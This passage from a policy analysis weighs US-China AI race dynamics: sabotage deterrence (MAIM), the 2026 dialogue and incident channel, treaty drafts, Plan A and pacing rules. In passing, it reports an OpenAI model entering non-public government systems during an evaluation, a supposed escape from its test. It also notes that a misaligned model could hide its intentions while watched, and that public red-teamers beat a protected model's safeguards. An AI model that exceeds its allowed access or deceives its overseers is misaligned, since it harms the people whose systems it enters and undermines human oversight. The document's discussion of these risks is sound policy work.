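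Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to work because sabotage is much easier than defence. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A rival could also attack the site during construction. States that understood this would expect any bid for dominance to fail, and the resulting stalemate could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

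They do not expect the stalemate to last on its own. They want governments to make clear to each other how they would escalate, improve their cyberweapons so they don't have to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They also want enough transparency for governments to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

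Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. The threat will deter a rival only if the government can detect the project in advance, the rival knows what would provoke sabotage, and the sabotage is likely to succeed.

#### Seeing the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would take little more than an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also expects American security to be too weak to keep China from following technical developments. However, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

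METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this objection, since even evaluators with inside access could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. Spies who stole the same documents might be no more certain what they meant. A government could then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

#### Agreeing on a red line

A missile launch is easy to identify, but the automation of research is gradual and already well under way. Governments could disagree for months about whether the next improvement had crossed the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival considers the risk unacceptable, so each state has to guess how much risk its rivals will accept.

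A more precise line would reduce misunderstandings, but a rival would also know how far it could go without punishment, as Mueller notes about deterrence generally. An AI Frontiers reply to the critics concedes that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expects norms to change as the strategic situation becomes clearer. They may change, but a threat made before they do could look like ordinary aggression to the other side.

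#### Believing the threat

Mueller and RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr criticized threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that seeking total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, so sabotage would be self-defence. That argument may justify threatening sabotage, but it does not show that a government would carry out the threat against a nuclear power.

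Whether a government would sabotage a rival's AI project depends largely on whether it thinks superintelligence would let the rival rule the world. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists this belief among the four main claims behind MAIM. A government that doubted the claim would have little reason to risk nuclear war over a data centre, so under MAIM's own logic its rival could continue.

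#### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so hackers could damage one and its developers might blame ordinary bugs. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They cite several views, including that of David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Refining MAIM* (2025), his paper, identifies changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

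Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the saboteur but less effective as a deterrent. Developers who blame a failed training run on a bug will try again. If they discover the sabotage, they may be deterred, but their government may also retaliate.

Even successful sabotage might delay a project only briefly. At the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, a project destroyed today could start again next year with a third of the chips. Its smaller size would make it easier to hide, and its owners would know to hide it. Mueller adds that crippling America's large AI industry by physical force would take more than a few small strikes with low casualties.

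#### Keeping the conflict limited

A clearly defined escalation ladder does not guarantee that both sides will stop at the same rung. If China damaged an American data centre, the United States could damage a Chinese one in return. But a country losing the race might welcome that exchange. Mueller, citing the earlier RAND critique, compares it to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. To deter China, the United States would therefore have to threaten something worse, and carrying out that threat would widen the conflict.

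A government may also be unable to tell who attacked it, or whether anyone did. It can easily identify the source of a large missile strike, but a cooling system could fail because of an accident, a criminal group or a foreign spy. A government that expects sabotage is more likely to blame it for a breakdown, so even an ordinary fault could provoke retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that rivals would try to sabotage a serious bid for dominance, but the evidence that this would produce a stable peace is much weaker. Rivals could instead attack each other repeatedly, delaying each side's work and giving each more reason to hide it.

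Some of MAIM's critics would rather reduce the reasons to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country reaches AGI first. A country that expected to survive its rival's success would have less reason to prevent it. But spare data centres and tighter security take money and time that a racing country would rather spend on getting ahead.

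### Could a faster race be safer?

In her essay in a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities and intentions. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could make war less likely by shortening this period.

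She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a military exercise, or whether sanctions would lead to escalation. If rivals used similar forecasts, they might misread each other less often.

Faster development shortens the period of uncertainty, but it also leaves less time to resolve a crisis during that period and makes a lead of a few months more valuable. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so the faster development she had in mind may still have been much slower than the current pace at laboratories.

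Her argument also depends on governments being able to observe each other's progress through signs such as published tests and the size of data centres. She acknowledges that a country might lose an advantage by being open while its rival stayed secret, and a race makes governments fear this more. Openness could reduce miscalculation at any pace of development, so her argument for it does not depend on governments speeding up.

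## Talks and incident channels between governments

Governments can make a race less dangerous by holding regular talks, setting up a channel for reporting accidents, and sharing safety research. These steps are easier to agree on than a limit on AI development because they don't require either side to slow down or admit inspectors. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks and create an incident channel, but by early December neither the talks nor the channel had produced much that the public could see.

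### How talks affect a race

In a trust game, each country holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, so a mistaken belief can start a race that neither wanted. Regular talks give officials a chance to notice and correct such a mistake. If American analysts suspected that a new Chinese data centre housed a secret AGI project, American officials could ask about it. They could also learn who in Beijing makes decisions about AI and what Chinese officials mean by terms such as "loss of control".

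Officials learn more from facts they can check than from a rival's promise to hold back. In the trust game described earlier, a country benefits when its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it is planning. If the race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect information would not stop either country from racing.

Governments also tend to break off talks when relations are worst and talks are most needed. China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

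### How an incident channel works

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the model had entered Chinese military computers instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's machines and might have taken it for espionage or the start of an attack. American officials could use an incident channel to tell them that a model had escaped its test, which machines it was using and how to block it.

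An attacker could send the same message, so how much it reassures China depends on how often China expects attackers to lie. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. They expect the United States to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and a false one after 30% of attacks. A warning would then lower their estimate to 18%. If they expected warnings as often after attacks as after accidents, it would stay at 40%. Details that would help China stop the intrusion make a warning more believable, since an attacker would not want to give them away.

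With the same numbers, the chance of an attack rises to 82% if no warning comes. A channel therefore makes silence look suspicious, but the American government may be silent only because it relies on companies to notice and quickly report accidents, and it has not yet heard about this one. If Chinese officials overestimate how reliably companies do this, the channel could make them more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

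Governments may also prefer to hide an accident, because reporting it could embarrass them or reveal how capable a model is. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A channel that relies on people would also be too slow for the "flash war" that Brundage fears.

### What made the Cold War hotline useful

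During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. The link, popularly called the "red telephone", used a pair of teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech and give leaders time to think. Staff at the Pentagon tested it every hour.

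The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union supplemented their hotline with an agreement on nuclear accidents, which required each side to report certain events immediately. These included an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the appearance of unidentified objects on missile warning systems. A country that lost control of a weapon also had to try to make it harmless.

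An incident channel works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

### The American and Chinese record

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American team of technical experts meeting Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to different aims, with China using the talks largely to steady the whole relationship and the United States using them to manage technological risks. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second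 Trump administration never scheduled another round, and the Geneva channel lapsed, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes.

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would draw up a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from obtaining powerful models. As Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out, this shifted attention from military competition between the two states to criminals and terrorists, a threat both could agree on. This focus also left out the main danger of a race, which comes from what the governments and their own laboratories do.

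Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought officials might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

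Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel at their Washington summit later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

#### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The White House and China's State Council each published a description of what the leaders had agreed. Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they differ in small ways:

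| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title does not mean that the dialogue is about AI far more capable than humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it would matter if an agreement had to define which systems it covered, since one government could read "SI" as every chatbot and the other as a handful of the most powerful models.

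A larger disagreement is over where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

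#### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. China's public summary of the agreement had listed neither subject.

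Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation alongside farm products and energy. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

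The leaders discussed AI in November, but as of 5 December there was no public report that the dialogue itself had taken place or that the incident channel was working. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

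### What remains undefined

The public documents do not specify what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report one, who staffs the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted these omissions in September, and EconoTimes found them still unresolved on 17 November. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

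China also appears to want the specifics settled. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that someone involved on the Chinese side said they were left until November because time was short. Its article on Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes that the governments first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.

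Defining a reportable incident is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because an unexplained threat of a nuclear detonation is rare and obvious, while AI agents misbehave often and usually do little damage. If governments had to report every case, important warnings would get lost among trivial ones, but if they reported only disasters, the warnings would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. One workable rule would be to report any case in which a model enters or damages a computer system in the other country without permission. Officials could recognise such a case without first agreeing on how intelligent the model was or whether it had "escaped".

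It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent and He, who run the trade negotiations, are in charge of the dialogue. They meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which could help the dialogue last longer than the one in Geneva. But trade negotiators would be poor at judging a possible cyberattack at short notice, and a trade dispute could interrupt talks about safety. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

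Sarah Kreps, whose argument for faster development appeared earlier, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also want to use AI to compete, which makes bold joint action very difficult. An incident channel is a realistic aim because it serves both countries even while they compete.

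### Sharing safety research

A country in a race may also gain by making its rival's work safer. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming them. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. Similar locks on Soviet weapons would help protect Americans from an unauthorized launch without making the warheads more powerful. American officials could also explain the principle without revealing their weapon designs. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to know how much the American disclosures contributed.

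AI has fewer methods that improve only safety. Safety researchers helped develop a technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers to make them behave as intended, and companies then used it to turn raw language models into popular chatbots. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better worker, hacker or weapons designer. Research into how a model works internally can also make it more capable, and sharing that research may reveal how a company built the model.

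Rivals can relatively safely share what went wrong in an accident and how to prevent another. A laboratory could explain how a supposedly sealed test environment came to be connected to the internet without revealing anything about how it trained the model. Governments can also share procedures, such as who may stop a dangerous test, and general methods for checking whether a model deceives its supervisors. They have to be more careful about sharing tests, because a developer that has the exact questions can train its model to pass them, and a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information useful for making one.

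They could also run the same test separately and compare only the results. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic but recommends exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

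Chinese researchers would learn more from the exchange at first, because they cannot freely test the most capable American models, while American researchers can already test China's open models without asking. American officials may see that imbalance as a reason to refuse, although it would also make an American offer valuable to China.

Shared safety research can make countries more willing to race. In the earlier case, mutual restraint makes sense only if racing carries more than a 10% risk of catastrophe. If shared research lowered that risk from 15% to 8%, it would nearly halve the danger for countries that were going to race anyway. But if fear of catastrophe had been holding both countries back, each would now prefer to race, and the danger would rise from almost nothing to 8%. This objection to shared research is weak today because laboratories in both countries are already building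 more powerful systems. It would be stronger if governments had agreed to stop and were deciding when to resume.

### Wider forums

Most countries are not part of the talks between the United States and China, though an accident or a war could harm them too. A series of international summits has let some of them express their views. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States and China both signed the declaration on catastrophic risks mentioned earlier. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence overseen by experts nominated by some 30 countries, including China. The report is a modest form of shared safety research that gives governments a common set of facts to discuss.

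At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Later summits moved away from safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 put more weight on investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India's summit in February 2026 concentrated on spreading the technology's benefits. None of these summits created a duty to report accidents or a way to punish a government that broke its commitments.

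Britain hopes to do more when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree to keep humans in control of AI, with provisions on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure rules could extend incident reporting well beyond two countries, and might supply the definition that the American and Chinese channel lacks. But the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports, so Britain may have to choose between firm commitments and American participation.

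## Agreements to slow or limit development

Unlike talks, which require very little of governments, an agreement to slow AI development would require them to give something up. The most detailed proposals come from researchers and a company head rather than from governments. One would halt progress until superintelligence can be built safely, another would let progress continue slowly under joint supervision, and a third would only make companies wait between generations of models.

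### A treaty to halt progress

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a moratorium as a treaty of fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Their draft limits the number of operations used to train a model:

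- **Below 10²² operations**, anyone may train a model without permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴**, developers must hand over their code and give supervised access to their data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴**, the draft bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
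- **Models that already exist** may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The ceiling is low even by the standards of 2025, when DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft also controls chips, so that nobody can train a large model in secret. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

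#### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on compute would not stop progress for long, because algorithms keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a model that needs 100 times the permitted compute today would fit within the limit in a little over four years. A single discovery can also save years. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold.

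The draft therefore bans or supervises research on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. They acknowledge that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

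The draft dates from a time when it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much by themselves. It warned that once models could automate much of that research, governments would have to control what people used them for, as well as how people trained new ones. AI now does much of this work, so an agreement signed today would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

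#### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Its decisions would require consensus, so either country could block them. The council could add members and consult other states, but it would not have to follow their advice.

This arrangement could preserve today's distribution of power. States that stayed outside would by default be barred from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. Even member states would need the council's unanimous consent to import chipmaking equipment. A country that hoped to build its own AI industry would depend on the two governments with the most to lose from new competitors.

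Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can react quickly, and that an uncontrolled race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer their agreement to a race, but a weaker reason for other countries to accept having no vote, especially since those countries would also suffer if either power broke the rules.

#### What would happen to violators

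A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, against a state inside or outside the agreement. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action, and the council would review the action.

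Enforcing the agreement could start the war it is meant to prevent. The draft has a clearer red line than MAIM, the sabotage scheme described earlier, and requires gentler measures first where there is time. But a state that never signed would not have promised to refrain from retaliation, and a state already breaking the agreement might break that promise too. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq's weapons programmes and Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how China would respond to an American strike on its data centres, or how the United States would respond to a Chinese one.

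The council would help little in such a dispute. Even inspecting a suspected site requires consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its ability to deter the other.

#### A start in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once. In a hypothetical sequence, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical services. They would then open secure channels, tell each other confidentially about their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify compliance only after taking these steps.

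The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Starting small makes agreement easier, but chips spread and algorithms improve while governments build trust, so the final limits become harder to enforce.

### Plan A: a slower route to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes to keep developing AI, but much more slowly. The forecasting group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the proposal Plan A and presents it as a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

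Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes its central deal, in which the United States and China locate existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and put all of them in data centres that the other country can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba keep training and selling models, but no model may exceed a capability limit that both governments raise at the same pace.

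Each government regulates its own companies. Other countries join later and get access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but they have little influence over what the rules are.

#### Making research public

Unlike the Scher draft, Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models and what they are doing on their research computers, while customers' conversations would stay private. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that this would improve safety research, expose dangerous practices and let the public see what values a company was giving its models. It would also help other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because a few leaders would otherwise control the most powerful systems.

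In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Researchers around the world notice at once because the work is public. American regulators want to ban the method because a safety test before release would not show what a model might learn later, but Chinese regulators think the method is safe. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

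*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on a forum, objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling such a dispute and leaves the outcome to bargaining power. Without a procedure, it argues, governments would be reluctant to give each other power over their economies. One of the plan's authors replied that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better institution. The Scher draft includes an institution for settling disputes, but its vetoes could produce the same deadlock.

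#### Why wait until 2040?

In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short, partly because a misaligned model that knew it was being watched could hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. Developers may also need to abandon an approach and repeat a long training run.

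The plan does not extend the pause much longer because the agreement might collapse or a country could use its hidden chips to build superintelligence. The group estimates that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade, but better chips and algorithms would meanwhile make secret projects easier. The pause can continue past the planned date if alignment remains unsolved.

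Delay also causes harm, because people would die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured, and the world would spend longer exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe today, each five years of preparation halves that risk, and each year of waiting adds half a percentage point of risk from other dangers. The first year of delay lowers the AI risk by about 2.6 points and is clearly worthwhile. By the thirteenth year, the reduction is slightly less than half a point, so waiting longer does more harm than good. If other dangers added a full point a year, it would be best to stop waiting after seven years.

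These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly preparation would reduce the risk. They still show why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about how long a moratorium should last. Plan A also gives up fewer of AI's benefits than a complete halt would, because the AI it permits is already powerful enough to transform medicine and the economy. In the scenario, output roughly doubles every year, although by 2036 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

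#### What if the deal collapsed?

Plan A restrains software development while countries continue to build data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

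To deter cheating, the plan would place each country's data centres within the other's reach. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres before the cheating succeeded. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other.

Forethought doubts that the rival would enforce the agreement by destroying the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Both countries would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, since these could quickly rebuild what was destroyed, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Fear of retaliation, which discourages attacks in nuclear deterrence, would here discourage the attack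 meant to enforce the agreement.

Forethought would rather begin by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved too restrictive, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres that were already valuable. However, developers might get the same capability from smaller models that do not reason in readable text and would therefore be harder to supervise.

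#### Helping the country that is behind

Published research and shared chip supplies would let China nearly catch up with the United States. Forethought warns that if the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. Under the Scher draft, the United States would also give up its technological lead.

But a deal that preserved America's lead would give China little reason to sign. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A because a supervised tie is better than losing. The forum critic doubts that Chinese leaders think they are losing, given their country's strength in robots, electricity and manufacturing. The author who replied agreed that such confidence would weaken China's interest in a deal, but said it would strengthen America's. The United States' choice depends on whether it fears a stronger China more than an uncontrolled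 race.

Kokotajlo thinks there is a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen, and about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

### Pacing without a general pause

A government can also slow only the most dangerous part of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter did not call for an immediate halt.

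Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved towards the same position during the year. In June he proposed binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with technical tests for the most advanced models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for American law. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

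Amodei opposes a general pause, and warned in September that refusing to build AI could leave authoritarian powers to build it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the wait.

A fixed wait between generations of AI slows gradual progress only a little, but it slows a runaway acceleration a lot. Suppose four generations take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build, or 225 days in total. If nothing else advanced during the waits, a 75-day wait between generations would double the total to 450 days. It would also limit development to about five generations a year, however fast the models became. In practice, older models would keep working during each wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

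American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would add up to six to nine months over three generations, so on paper the United States could lose its lead in that time. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other. He now recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

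#### The charge of regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

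Amodei answers in his September essay that Anthropic has long supported regulation, even though doing so brought accusations of this kind. Consistency does not rule out self-interest, so a better test is whom the rules would burden. A small company would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for tests and resident evaluators, but the wait would mainly delay frontier companies, including Anthropic, and give followers time to catch up. If lawmakers applied the whole plan only to the most powerful models, the charge would be much weaker. Letting the government block training would also answer part of Karpf's objection, as long as officials rather than companies set the standard.

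Laboratories could act sooner by agreeing among themselves. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September urged them to negotiate a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify, without waiting for new laws. However, any company could leave such a framework when a rival pulled ahead.

### How an agreement ends

The waits Amodei describes would end automatically. Governments that agreed to a longer limit would need to decide in advance what would end it, and the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow show the risk of relying only on an expiry date.

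The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to Finke, it had a 15-year term and allowed five-year extensions. Either country could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. New START, signed in 2010, had a ten-year term, allowed one extension of up to five years, and required three months' notice for withdrawal. The two countries extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.

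Neither treaty specified how the world would have to become safer before the limits could end. New START lapsed when relations between the United States and Russia were very bad. Russia had already stopped taking part without formally withdrawing, which suggests that a notice period does little to restrain a government that no longer wants to cooperate.

The sudden end of an agreement would be more dangerous for AI than for missiles, which take years to build. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips could exceed the researchers' limit on training compute in less than three hours. The same chips could train a model with 100 times that much compute in about twelve days.

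#### Why the aim matters

Finke argues that governments need to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit itself. Suppose one government fears loss of control and another fears mass unemployment. If researchers solve alignment, the first will want to lift the limit and the second will not. Without a stated aim, each can accuse the other of bad faith.

Even when governments agree on an aim, it is hard to test whether they have achieved it. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't measure danger, and companies can spend the final months preparing to race. A period without serious accidents shows only that existing models are fairly safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Governments could also exempt only a single joint project from the limit, but they would still have to decide when that project was safe.

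Progress in safety is the most relevant test for lifting a limit and one of the hardest to judge. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have lifted the limit too early.

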